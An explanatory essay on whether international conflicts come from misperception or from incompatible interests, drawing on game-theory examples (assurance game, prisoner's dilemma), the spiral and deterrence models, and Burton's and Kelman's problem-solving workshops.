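# Misperception or conflicting interests: what communication can settle in international negotiation

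## What it means for a conflict to be subjective or objective

Negotiation between states, firms or other organisations is largely an exchange of information about what each side wants, fears and intends to do. How far this exchange can go towards ending a dispute depends on the cause of the dispute. If two governments are arming because each wrongly thinks the other plans to attack, talking may be enough, provided each can believe what it hears. If they both want the same province, a frank conversation will help them understand why they disagree, but may also leave them less hopeful of agreeing.

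A dispute is usually called a *subjective conflict* if it would end once each side held true beliefs about the other's aims, strength and acts. An *objective conflict* would remain even if both sides had full and correct information, because they cannot both get all that they want. This full-information test defines the two terms, though nobody can run it on a real dispute. A *misperception* is a false belief about the other side's aims, strength or acts.

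Most real disputes seem to be partly subjective and partly objective. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes the quarrel between the United States and China over Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that his country's policy had not changed and implied that China's had. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said at the same conference that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were changing the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing arrangements, while China saw it as a serious escalation. Full information might well clear up what each side meant by such acts, but it would not settle who should govern Taiwan.

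### Whether interests exist apart from beliefs

The definition of objective conflict assumes that parties have aims that an informed observer could, in principle, list and compare. Some conflict researchers reject this assumption. Jacob Bercovitch (1984), in *Social Conflicts and Third Parties*, a study of mediation, describes the dispute and says nobody has clearly resolved it.

The subjective approach holds that conflicts are fundamentally about values, and that values depend on perception. On this view, two parties are in conflict if and only if they think they are. The supply of things they value is also not fixed, because people redefine what they want during a quarrel. A mediator who makes the parties more aware of their own assumptions may help them turn opposed values into shared ones. Fisher (2008) traces the social-psychological study of international conflict, which gained ground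 in the 1960s, to phenomenology, the school of philosophy that starts from subjective experience.

Defenders of the objective approach hold that a conflict exists wherever interests are incompatible, even if nobody has noticed. On this view, labour and management are in conflict because of the positions they occupy, and so are a master and a contented slave who bears him no ill will. Changing what they think of each other would not resolve the conflict, so the situation itself has to change. Bercovitch worries that this approach lets the analyst, rather than the parties, decide that there is a conflict, and that the analyst brings his own values to the decision.

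A slave who sees no conflict with his master is a problem for both the subjective and the objective view. If conflict exists only where people perceive it, a master can end the conflict by keeping his slaves ignorant enough, which is hard to accept. But if the analyst may overrule the parties, he can attribute every denial of conflict to "false consciousness", and it becomes unclear what could show him to be wrong.

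Bercovitch uses a scheme by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who treats a conflict as a triangle of situation, attitudes and behaviour. Incompatible goals are part of the situation, and hostile beliefs are part of the attitudes. In *Conflict, Change and Conflict Resolution*, Christopher Mitchell uses an extended version in which each corner affects the others. For instance, violence changes what its victims think of the attacker, and contempt for an enemy makes the next attack easier. He also reports Dennis Sandole's observation that a long conflict may continue less because of the original clash of goals than because each side is retaliating against the other. A quarrel over land can in this way gain a second cause, which would remain even if the land were divided fairly.

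Mitchell brings belief into even conflicts over scarce goods, where the objective approach seems safest. He quotes what the economist Kenneth Boulding called the Duchess's Law, after *Alice in Wonderland*: "The more there is of yours, the less there is of mine". But he describes the parties to such conflicts as fighting over a good that both *perceive* they cannot enjoy together. Elsewhere, in *Beyond Resolution* (2002), he writes of incompatible interests emerging into the parties' consciousness, which makes sense only if the interests already existed. One can probably do useful work on conflict without choosing between these two ways of describing it.

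The full-information test avoids part of the problem because it needs no theory of what people ought to want. It takes each party's aims as they stand and corrects only its beliefs about the other side. But many aims depend on beliefs. A government that wants more missiles because it fears its neighbour will stop wanting them once the fear goes, so the test has to apply to what the parties want for its own sake. Some on the subjective side hope that mutual understanding can change even those deeper wants. If it can, talking might resolve a few objective conflicts, but by changing what the parties want rather than by correcting a mistake. Full information can also start a quarrel. Two governments that have signed the same text but read its key word differently may live peacefully until they discover the difference.

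People can disagree in a similar way about what counts as the end of a conflict. Bercovitch borrows a distinction from an earlier book by Mitchell. A conflict is *settled* when destructive behaviour and hostile attitudes have lessened, and *resolved* when the parties have come to see or judge the underlying situation differently. Mitchell later describes resolution more modestly, as an acceptable and lasting solution to the issues in one particular conflict, after which the same parties may well fall out again over something else.

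### One table, two problems

A small example shows the difference between error and interest. Two parties, A and B, which could be firms or states, must each choose whether to comply with a costly safety-testing standard or cut corners. Each chooses without seeing what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, uses numbers called *payoffs* to measure how good each outcome is for each party.

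Each party gets 1 if both comply and 0 if both cut corners. If only one complies, it bears the cost of testing and gets −*l*, while its rival saves the money and gets *g*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the same payoffs to study war and peace, with a "dovish" action in place of complying and a "hawkish" one in place of cutting corners.

Let *l* be 1 and *g* be 0.5. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

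| Assurance game | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better to comply if B complies (1 against 0.5) and to cut corners if B cuts corners (0 against −1). A game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise, is called an *assurance game*. It is also known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a less valuable hare alone.

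A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Suppose A thinks that B will comply with probability *p*. Complying then brings A an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and cutting corners brings 0.5*p*, so complying is better only when *p* is above two thirds. If A puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will cut corners, because that brings 0.3 on average and complying brings 0.2. If B reasons in the same way, both get 0, although both would have preferred to comply and get 1.

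Now raise *g* to 1.5 and leave everything else alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, getting 1.5 rather than 1 if B complies and 0 rather than −1 if B does not. Both parties still prefer joint compliance to joint corner-cutting, and this combination makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*. By the same calculation as before, complying would be better for A only if 2*p* − 1 exceeded 1.5*p*. That would require *p* to be above 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. So no belief about B's conduct, true or false, can make compliance A's better choice. Changing one payoff has turned the assurance game's problem of belief into a problem of interest.

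An outsider who sees both parties cutting corners cannot tell which game they are in, because they would act the same way in either game and probably give the same excuse, that they could not trust each other. Finding a misperception does not settle the question either. In the prisoner's dilemma, A may wrongly believe that B is reckless when B is only saving money, but both would keep cutting corners even if A learned the truth. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1983) pays particular attention to the difficulty of identifying misperceptions and then assessing their effects. A historian who finds false beliefs in the archives must still show that accurate beliefs would have prevented the war.

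B's response to proof that A has already complied would distinguish the two cases. With assurance payoffs, B complies in return, because it gets 1 for complying and 0.5 for cheating. With prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, B cheats, because it gets 1.5 for cheating and 1 for complying. But A loses 1 if it complies first and B has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. And if B mistakes A's compliance for cutting corners, B will cheat even if it has assurance payoffs.

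### Expectations and rival rules

Game theorists call a set of strategies an *equilibrium* when no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players cut corners. The assurance game has two in which neither player randomises, one where both comply and one where both cut corners. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the bad outcome remains an equilibrium even when both players would prefer peace.

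Some conflicts are, strictly speaking, neither subjective nor objective. Suppose that A and B know each other's payoffs exactly, but each expects the other to cut corners. Each therefore cuts corners, and both expectations turn out to be right. Neither party holds a false belief, so the conflict isn't subjective, but it isn't objective either, because their aims are compatible. It is surely closer to subjective conflict, since only their expectations keep them from cooperating, but the parties need a common plan more than they need better information about each other.

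Other disputes do not involve cheating. Suppose A and B both want a common testing standard, but A prefers outside audits and B prefers tests that each party runs itself and publishes.

| Standards game | B adopts audits | B adopts self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts audits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts self-testing** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Once A and B share a rule, neither gains by leaving it, so both rules are equilibria. But even if both knew every fact, A would still want audits and B would still want self-testing, so this is an objective conflict by the full-information test. It is far milder than the prisoner's dilemma, because even the party that accepts its less preferred rule gets 1 instead of 0. Talking can help the two coordinate on the same rule, but it cannot give both of them 2.

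### What one side knows and the other does not

So far everyone could read the tables. In practice A knows its own costs, strength and aims better than B does, and what one side knows about itself and the other does not is *private information*. A player's *type* is the set of private facts that fix its preferences. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model has two types: a "normal" player with assurance payoffs, and a "bad" one that always takes the hostile action, much as a player with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would. Two normal players can thus end up in conflict because neither can rule out that the other is bad. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this uncertainty mistrust, and keep "misperception" for the narrower case in which one side observes the other's act wrongly.)

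If B simply announces that it will comply, the announcement is *cheap talk*, meaning that B gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and A cannot check it. A B that planned not to comply fully would say the same, because it does best when A complies. A *costly signal* is an act that a party would avoid if it were not what it claims to be. For example, letting the other side's inspectors into one's test sites is a nuisance to a party that really tests but a disaster for one that does not.

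Spending money is not enough to show that a party is honest. Compared with both sides cutting corners, a willing party gains 1 if it persuades the other side and both comply, while a cheat with *g* at 1.5 gains 1.5 by fooling a partner that complies. The cheat could therefore spend more money on looking honest than the willing party could. An act is informative when a pretender loses more by it than an honest party does.

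### Three views

Researchers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about which cases are common. Some think conflict comes mainly from misperception. They suspect that many apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really assurance games between frightened parties. Their standard case is the spiral model, in which two sides that only want security arm out of fear and so confirm each other's fear. Others think conflict comes mainly from incompatible interests, which the parties often understand quite well. They accept that errors also matter, but typically errors of the opposite kind, as in the deterrence model, where an aggressor moves because it doubts the other side's strength or will. A third view is that misperceptions are real but last because conflicting interests give each side something to gain by hiding or exaggerating the facts that would correct them.

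Both sides of this argument accept that governments misjudge each other. They disagree about how much conflict would remain if governments stopped doing so, and about why the errors persist. Those who blame misperception expect little conflict to remain, and attribute the errors to fear and habits of mind, which patient contact might gradually reduce. Those who blame interests think most of the conflict would remain, and would rather change the payoffs than the beliefs. If interests sustain the errors, it makes little sense to correct beliefs before bargaining, because a party with a reason to bluff will keep bluffing while others try to correct them. More talk then helps only to the extent that honest parties can communicate in ways that bluffers would not copy.

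## The view that conflict comes mainly from misperception

People who blame misperception for most conflict begin with a situation in which nobody wants a fight. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears that another may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz named this circle the *security dilemma*. It can start even if no group is greedy, because none ever feels entirely safe.

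The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same circle at about the same time, and explained why the people inside it so rarely notice it. Robert Jervis quotes the passage in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). You know that you mean your rival no harm and want only guarantees of your own safety. Your rival cannot see into your mind, so he can never be as sure of this as you are, which you find very hard to remember. You feel your own fear but cannot feel his, so you do not understand why he should be nervous at all. But according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz, Butterfield's book *History and Human Relations* (1951) gave leaders and diplomats no prospect of overcoming their mutual suspicion.

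Jervis, an American political scientist, turned such observations into a list of hypotheses about how governments go wrong, and developed the spiral model further in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One hypothesis is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and suspicion usually feels like the safe choice. Another is that decision-makers see the other side as more centralised and disciplined than it is. A government knows how much muddle and disobedience goes into its own policies, but sees only the results of its rival's. In the late 1880s, for example, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Washington and Berlin each tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that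 the other side's were carrying out official policy.

Jervis also thought that governments which do not hide their intentions assume that others can see them. When a rival does something unwelcome, they attribute it to the rival's own motives and forget that it may be reacting to them. Together, these habits produce a spiral in which a government arms for safety, takes its neighbour's frightened response as unprovoked, and concludes that it was right to arm. Sanderson, a former head of the Foreign Office, tried to correct this habit in his reply to a British memorandum of 1907 that called Germany a threat. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", which screams whenever anybody approaches, though few of his countrymen could believe it.

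Jervis's evidence is a collection of historical cases, and he claims only that false alarms seem to outnumber cases in which an aggressor lulled its victims. He also doubts that governments should always correct for the bias. An unnecessary arms race is harmful, but trusting an aggressor may do more harm, so a government could reasonably err on the side of suspicion.

A spiral can also develop without any error. Sometimes a state knows that its defences threaten others and expects them to respond, but sees no other way to be safe. In the teaching note *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what spirals consist of. He calls this case a tragedy and would keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts that blunders feed. A government may wrongly believe that threats make others yield, as he thinks Kaiser Wilhelm II did, and answer each failure with a harsher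 threat. Or it may misjudge what its rival cares about. In 1950 the United States did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American troops away from the Yalu river, on its border with Korea. Better information about China's aims could have corrected that mistake, but information would do less for a state that already understands its rival's fear and arms anyway.

### How much mistrust cooperation can survive

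The claim that fear alone can cause conflict does not depend on psychology. In the assurance game from the safety-testing example, A complies only if it thinks that B will comply with a probability above two thirds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky turn this into a limit on mistrust. Let *m* be the probability that B is hostile and will cut corners whatever A does, and suppose that a willing B complies. Complying then brings A an average of (1 − *m*) − *ml*, and cutting corners brings (1 − *m*)*g*. Complying is at least as good when

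*m* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, the limit is one third. It applies to both parties, and if either party's doubts exceed it, both cut corners. If B is certain that A is willing, but A puts the chance that B is hostile at 40 per cent, A cuts corners. B knows about A's doubts and does the same. A government that wants peace therefore has to trust the other side as well as be trusted by it.

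The limit falls as the gain from surprise rises. If *g* rises to 0.9, A complies only if the chance that B is hostile is about 9 per cent or less. In military terms, *g* is the advantage of striking first, which depends on weapons and geography. Two pairs of states with the same suspicions may therefore end up differently, one at peace and the other at war. Mistrust below the limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both sides cutting corners is also an equilibrium.

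Even a few hostile leaders can do a lot of damage. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study leaders who differ by degrees in how much aggression costs them. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking costs a leader anything from 0 to 90, with every value equally likely. Attacking a peaceful neighbour brings a gain of 9, and staying peaceful while the neighbour attacks brings a loss of 100. The 10 per cent of leaders with a cost below 9 attack whatever they expect the neighbour to do.

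A leader with a cost of 15 would rather have peace. But a 10 per cent chance of meeting an attacker means an average loss of 10 from staying peaceful, compared with 6.9 from attacking, so this leader attacks too. So does every other leader with a cost up to about 18, which brings the share of attackers to 20 per cent. The greater risk then leads leaders with somewhat higher costs to attack. The share rises to 30 per cent, then 41, and so on until everybody attacks, although nine leaders in ten would have kept the peace if they had been sure that the other side would too.

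The contagion stops before reaching every leader only if some find aggression so costly that they would not attack even in self-defence. If costs ranged up to 200 instead of 90, only about 8 per cent of leaders would attack. Baliga and Sjöström also show that cheap talk can sometimes stop the contagion, provided the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour is small. No leader in this model misjudges the odds, but most pairs could live in peace if they had full information.

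### Moving in turn, and being misread

So far the parties have moved at the same time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider the case where A moves first and B responds to what it sees, though B may misread A's move. Suppose that when A complies, there is a 10 per cent chance that B mistakes this for corner-cutting, but that B never mistakes corner-cutting for compliance. Suppose also that a willing B copies whatever it thinks A has done.

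If A cuts corners, B does too, and A gets 0. If A complies, there is a 10 per cent chance that B misreads the act and cuts corners, which gives A −1. Otherwise A gets 1 if B is willing and −1 if B is hostile. If *m* is the probability A assigns to B being hostile, A's average payoff from complying is 0.9(1 − 2*m*) − 0.1, which is above 0 as long as *m* is below about 0.44. A can therefore comply even if it thinks B is 40 per cent likely to be hostile, whereas that was too much suspicion for A to comply when both moved at once.

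Moving in turn helps because B sees what A does before responding. A can no longer earn the 0.5 it got by cutting corners against a compliant B when both chose at once. The bad equilibrium also disappears when *m* is below 0.44. A knows that a willing B will answer compliance with compliance, so it gains by going first. But with these payoffs, if B misreads more than a quarter of A's conciliatory acts, cooperation can withstand less mistrust when the sides move in turn than when they move together.

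A single misread act can greatly damage trust. B might start by thinking it 40 per cent likely that A is hostile. If a hostile A would always appear to cut corners, and a willing A would give that impression only one time in ten, apparent corner-cutting raises B's estimate to 87 per cent. B has reasoned correctly from what it saw, but would be wrong to suspect A if A were willing.

### Spirals, traps and cycles

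What happens after such a mistake depends on whether A knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky have the two parties meet repeatedly and take turns going first. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that each party cares only about its payoff in the current round.

Suppose first that misreadings are public, so A can see when B mistakes A's compliance for corner-cutting. If B cuts corners in the next round, A can excuse it, because a willing B would do the same after that misreading, and A keeps complying. Eventually B reads one of A's acts correctly and learns that A is willing, because a hostile party never complies. Two willing parties are therefore certain to reach lasting cooperation, however many early misreadings occur.

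Now suppose that only B knows what B saw. B misreads A's compliance in the first round and cuts corners in the second. A sees this but can't tell whether B misread A's act, A is misreading B's, or B is hostile. With the same numbers as before, A raises its estimate that B is hostile from 40 to 78 per cent, far above the limit of 44. So A cuts corners in the third round. B expected this and learns nothing from it, because by now even a willing A would cut corners, and both sides go on doing so for ever.

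Acemoglu and Wolitzky attribute this trap to two problems together: B misreads A's act, and A doesn't know how B has read it, which they call *misunderstanding*. Misreadings are surely more often private than known to both sides, since a government can hardly tell whether its neighbour saw a border skirmish as one lieutenant's folly or as a change of strategy. The two sides then give different accounts of who started the fighting. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

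Short memory can end such a conflict. Suppose each generation of leaders knows only what the other side seemed to do last time. At first, a hostile act is strong evidence of a hostile rival. But the longer the two sides have been dealing with each other, the more chances they have had to start a conflict by mistake, and the weaker the present conflict is as evidence about either of them. Eventually a leader who is willing to make peace tries it again, and the peace lasts until the next misreading.

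Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeatedly between 1851 and 1902 and again in the 1940s. After the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, Conservatives saw the riots in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and the fighting grew into a long civil war. In 1957, hard-liners negotiated a power-sharing agreement that brought a truce. The case fits the model only in part, because the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals would grow popular enough to shut them out of power for good, and that fear may have been accurate.

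### How rare are tragic spirals?

Andrew Kydd, who did much to put the spiral model into mathematical form, argues that spirals between states that only want security should account for a small share of conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) shows that an arms build-up can rationally increase a rival's fear, without any psychological bias. But a state that only wants security can also hold back to show that it is harmless, and weak states and those that would suffer greatly in a war are especially likely to do so. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argues that trustworthy states do sometimes fight, but that an observer who sees a conflict should become more convinced that the states in it are untrustworthy.

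The safety-testing example shows why. If each party has a true probability of 40 per cent of being hostile, 36 per cent of pairs consist of two willing parties. If A moves first and B misreads a tenth of conciliatory acts, one in ten of these pairs falls into conflict, or 3.6 per cent of all pairs. The other 64 per cent of pairs contain at least one hostile party and always end in conflict. Only about 5 per cent of conflicts are therefore tragic. If B misreads one act in a hundred, the tragic share falls below 1 per cent.

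Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds for a single meeting but can fail for a long relationship. When misreadings become rarer, spirals start less often, but each one damages trust more and lasts longer. In their short-memory model with the numbers used here, a willing pair makes a fresh start every 18 rounds if it misreads a tenth of conciliatory acts, but only every 114 rounds if it misreads a hundredth. The table shows the share of conflict that occurs between two willing parties, measured in pairs for a single meeting and in rounds for a long relationship.

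| Chance of misreading a conciliatory act | Single meeting | Long relationship with short memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 19% |

As the chance of misreading approaches zero, the figure for the single meeting also falls to zero, but the one for the long relationship settles at about 18 per cent. Better observation alone would therefore not eliminate tragic conflict. That result depends heavily on the parties' forgetfulness. With full memory, a misreading in the first round sets off the permanent trap, and this becomes less likely as misreadings in general become rarer. It also matters that the parties in these models ignore the future. Kydd has studied a two-round game in which willing states may cooperate at first even though they are too mistrustful to do so in a single round. They do this because a good start lets them cooperate again. Real governments probably fall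 between these cases. They keep archives and think about the next crisis, but they lose some of their memory of why the last quarrel began when officials retire.

A second reply goes back to Jervis. The calculation that makes tragic spirals rare assumes that suspicion is accurate on average, so that 40 per cent of parties are hostile and each party puts the chance that the other is hostile at 40 per cent. Suppose instead that governments think half of their rivals are hostile when only one in twenty is. In the safety-testing example, every pair would then cut corners, and 90 per cent of these conflicts would be tragic. Kydd and those who expect many tragedies therefore disagree partly about how well suspicion matches real hostility, which is very hard to establish. Even Jervis did not think that every rivalry was a spiral. He wrote in *Psychology and Security* that greater American conciliation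 in the Cold War might have brought a détente, but only a temporary one.

### Burton's controlled communication

B would learn little from another declaration of peaceful intentions by A, since A could make one whether or not it was sincere. The difference between public and private misreadings suggests that B could help more by telling A how it has read A's acts. Diplomats seldom have such conversations, since they meet to bargain and to defend their governments' records.

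John Burton, an Australian diplomat who became an academic in London, tried to arrange meetings between parties to international conflicts. Emery, who took part in the first attempt, describes it in *The Rationalization of Conflict* (1966). Burton thought that political science could not advance without active involvement in international conflict, similar to the practical work that the Tavistock Institute, a British centre for applied social science, did in its own field. He had personal contacts in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, whose conflict was deadlocked, and all three agreed to meet a small group under the institute's auspices. An exercise on Cyprus followed in 1966.

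Burton called the method *controlled communication* and, in *Controlled Communication in the Resolution of Conflict* (1969), likened it to case work, in which a professional studies one client's troubles closely. Representatives of the parties talk to each other, and a panel of social scientists controls the discussion. According to Mitchell, the early exercises led to the principles that such meetings should be facilitative, diagnostic and non-judgemental. The panel helps the parties examine how the conflict arose and what keeps it going, but does not rule on who is right.

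Burton went further than Herz or Jervis, holding that even conflicts that look objective rest on beliefs and values the parties can revise. Suppose two governments claim the same valley, each to keep artillery away from its towns. If one discovers that it has underestimated how much it would lose in the struggle, or that a demilitarised valley would protect its towns equally well, it may come to want the valley less. On Burton's account, the parties' aims are incompatible only as long as their priorities stay the same.

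This is plausible for aims that serve some further purpose. It is less plausible for a valley that both sides hold sacred, and there the claim is hard to test. Its defenders can attribute a workshop's success to the parties revising their values and its failure to analysis that did not go deep enough. Burton later relied on a theory of basic human needs, which is the subject of Väyrynen's thesis, *John Burton's Problem-Solving Conflict Resolution Theory*. According to that theory, people may revise their views about what would make them secure, but they will not give up wanting security, and one side's security need not come at the expense of the other's.

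### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, an American social psychologist, sat on the panel of the Cyprus exercise and described the encounter with Burton as a turning point in his life. He went on to develop *interactive problem solving*, mostly with Israelis and Palestinians. A typical workshop brought together a handful of people from each side for a few days, such as members of parliament, party activists, journalists, academics and former officials. Kelman looked for people who held no office but whom leaders listened to, because an official has to defend a position and cannot easily think aloud. Participants spoke only for themselves, and nobody was allowed to quote them afterwards.

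A small group of social scientists ran the meeting without proposing a settlement. They first asked each side to explain its needs and fears until the other side understood them. The participants then looked together for solutions that would meet both sides' needs. After that, they discussed the political obstacles each side faced at home and how the other might help to overcome them. Participants were not supposed to argue about who had started the conflict, except where this helped to explain how people felt about it now.

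In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, such a meeting might turn a private misreading into one that both sides know about, but only if the participants are honest. A hostile party that had deliberately cut corners could also claim to have misread the other side's conduct. Participants who are not negotiating have less to gain from making this claim falsely, which is one argument for keeping officials out of the meeting.

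There is little evidence on whether these meetings worked. Indonesia and Malaysia made peace in August 1966, a few months after Burton's meetings, and he could point to this as a success. But Sukarno, the Indonesian president who had led the confrontation, had lost power to General Suharto that March, and this change would probably have ended the confrontation anyway. Kelman noted that some of his participants later joined the official talks between Israelis and Palestinians, and he believed that the workshops had helped prepare people and ideas for the 1993 Oslo agreement. However, he had picked influential people who were willing to meet the enemy, and some of them would surely have taken part in negotiations without the workshops.

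Evaluations of the wider field generally find that workshop participants leave with a more detailed and less hostile picture of the other side, but they find much less evidence that governments changed course. The organisers wrote many of the reports themselves, and few workshops had a comparison group or long-term follow-up.

Critics argue that this gap between people and policy arises because a participant who changes her mind in private talks goes home to a government, a party and a public that took no part in them. If she reports that the enemy is frightened rather than wicked, her colleagues may decide that she has gone soft and stop listening to her.

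This problem shaped Kelman's choice of participants. He wanted politically active people in the mainstream of their own community, because they can carry ideas into newspapers, party meetings and ministers' offices, and some of them will later hold office themselves. He also wanted the two sides to form an uneasy coalition, working together on a common problem without becoming too close or giving up their loyalty to their own side, because friends of the enemy have little influence at home. This is a sensible reply, but it limits what a workshop can do, because the more a workshop changes the participants, the harder they will find it to persuade anyone else.

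## The view that conflict comes mainly from incompatible interests

People who blame incompatible interests for most conflict would not expect peace to follow if a workshop participant convinced her government that the enemy is frightened rather than wicked, because a frightened enemy can still want the same land. They think that governments in a long dispute usually know fairly well what the other side wants, and arm for that reason. According to New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations*, parties sometimes fight precisely because they understand each other's interests.

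### When reassurance invites demands

The *deterrence model* begins with an aggressor that wants more than it admits, whereas the spiral model begins with two states that want only to be safe. The aggressor's neighbour mistakes this ambition for a grievance and makes a concession. The aggressor concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the neighbour finally refuses, the aggressor thinks the refusal is a bluff, presses on, and starts a war that early resistance might have prevented. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938. Contrary to the spiral model, the deterrence model holds that threats are safer than concessions and that reassurance invites new demands.

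The teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* points out that this account contains two misperceptions, one more than the spiral model. The neighbour wrongly expects concessions to satisfy the aggressor, and the aggressor wrongly expects the neighbour not to carry out its later threats. People who favour deterrence think these errors occur where the two sides' aims really do clash. Accurate beliefs might prevent the war, because the aggressor would see that attacking wouldn't benefit it, but it would still want its neighbour's land.

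Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), gives examples of both misperception and incompatible interests. In September 1939 Hitler expected Britain and France to fight, but doubted that they would continue once Poland had fallen. Many Japanese leaders expected the attack on Pearl Harbor to start a limited war that would end in a settlement. If the defenders could have proved their resolve in these cases, it might have made a difference. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but the difficulty was that the North would rather fight the threatened war than give up reunification. Had the Americans understood this, they might have chosen a different policy, but the two sides would still have wanted incompatible things.

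Whether a concession is wise depends on the other side's aims. Suppose a government loses 2 by conceding and 10 by going to war. If the other side has limited aims, conceding ends the dispute, while refusing starts a spiral that leads to war. If the other side is an aggressor, it backs down when refused, and the government loses nothing. Conceding to an aggressor only postpones the war, in which the government then loses 15 because the aggressor has grown stronger, making the total loss 17. With these numbers, conceding is better only if the chance of facing an aggressor is below 32 per cent.

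The teaching note lists several things that should shift this judgement. A concession is more dangerous if it helps the other side take more later, as giving up a fortified border would. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to infer that its threats caused the concession. Conceding to a claim that both sides think legitimate reveals less weakness. However, some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors. A state that forgets each of its attacks as soon as it makes them will mistake firmness for hostility, and may be safer to appease.

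### Why well-informed states might still compete

The deterrence model assumes an aggressor, but realists, the international relations scholars who put power and survival first, argue that states would compete even without one. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz starts, as Herz did, from the lack of any authority above states. A state offered a deal that benefits both sides must therefore ask who will gain more, because the other side may use a larger gain against it. John Mearsheimer goes further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers try to gain power at each other's expense because a state is safest as the strongest in its region, and each region can have only one strongest state.

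Mearsheimer's argument also rests on uncertainty about both present and future intentions, and frank talk can reveal only the present ones. A government can truthfully reveal that it is peaceful, but it cannot speak for whoever governs in twenty years. It also cannot bind its successors. As Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority, so they cannot guarantee their promises. Two governments could hold only true beliefs about each other and still arm. Realists and spiral theorists describe much the same fear, but realists think it is mostly well founded.

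Joseph Grieco turned the concern with who gains more into a formula, and used it against scholars who thought that international institutions could overcome most obstacles to cooperation. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) he argues that they had misunderstood the realist account of anarchy. If a state gains *V* from a deal and its partner gains *W*, the state values the deal at

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

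where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Say a trade agreement would bring A 3 and B 5. If A cares only about its own gain, *k* is 0 and the deal is worth 3. With *k* at 1 it is worth 1, and with *k* at 2 it is worth −1, so A refuses. B may have been entirely honest about its own gain of 5, and this honesty is what puts A off. B could save the deal by paying A 1, which would leave each with 4. A concern for relative gains therefore blocks agreement mainly where the parties cannot divide the gains more evenly.

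Concern for relative gains can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the safety-testing example with *g* at 0.5, A gets 1 if both comply. If A cuts corners while B complies, A gets 0.5 and B gets −1, a gap of 1.5. Under Grieco's formula, cheating is then worth 0.5 + 1.5*k* to A, which exceeds the 1 from mutual compliance when *k* is above a third. Each party then does better by cheating, though both would have cooperated if they had looked only at their own payoffs.

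Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states. He argues that they matter much less when there are more than two states, or when the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. The safety-testing example can show why. If A compares itself with the average of all other states, and bystanders get 0, then A gets ahead of B by cheating but loses some of the lead over the bystanders that cooperation would have brought. The table shows how large *k* must be before A would rather cheat a partner that complies.

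| Number of states | Joint compliance brings A and B 1 each | Joint compliance brings A and B 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1/3 | above 1 |
| 3 | above 1 | never |
| 4 | above 3 | never |
| 5 or more | never | never |

Larger joint gains and more competitors both make cooperation easier. But this reply relies on an average across competitors, and a state that fears one rival far more than all the others is in practice in the situation shown in the first row. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that *k* should not be treated as a fixed taste, because states worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could easily turn it into military force, and much less when war would be too destructive to be worth starting.

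### Honest parties in a prisoner's dilemma

When parties gain by cheating, they may learn more about each other from honest talks without changing what they do. In the safety-testing example with *g* at 1.5, A and B might meet the day before they choose, and each might sincerely say that it intends to comply. But the more A trusts B, the surer A is of getting 1.5 by cheating rather than 1 by complying, and B is in the same position.

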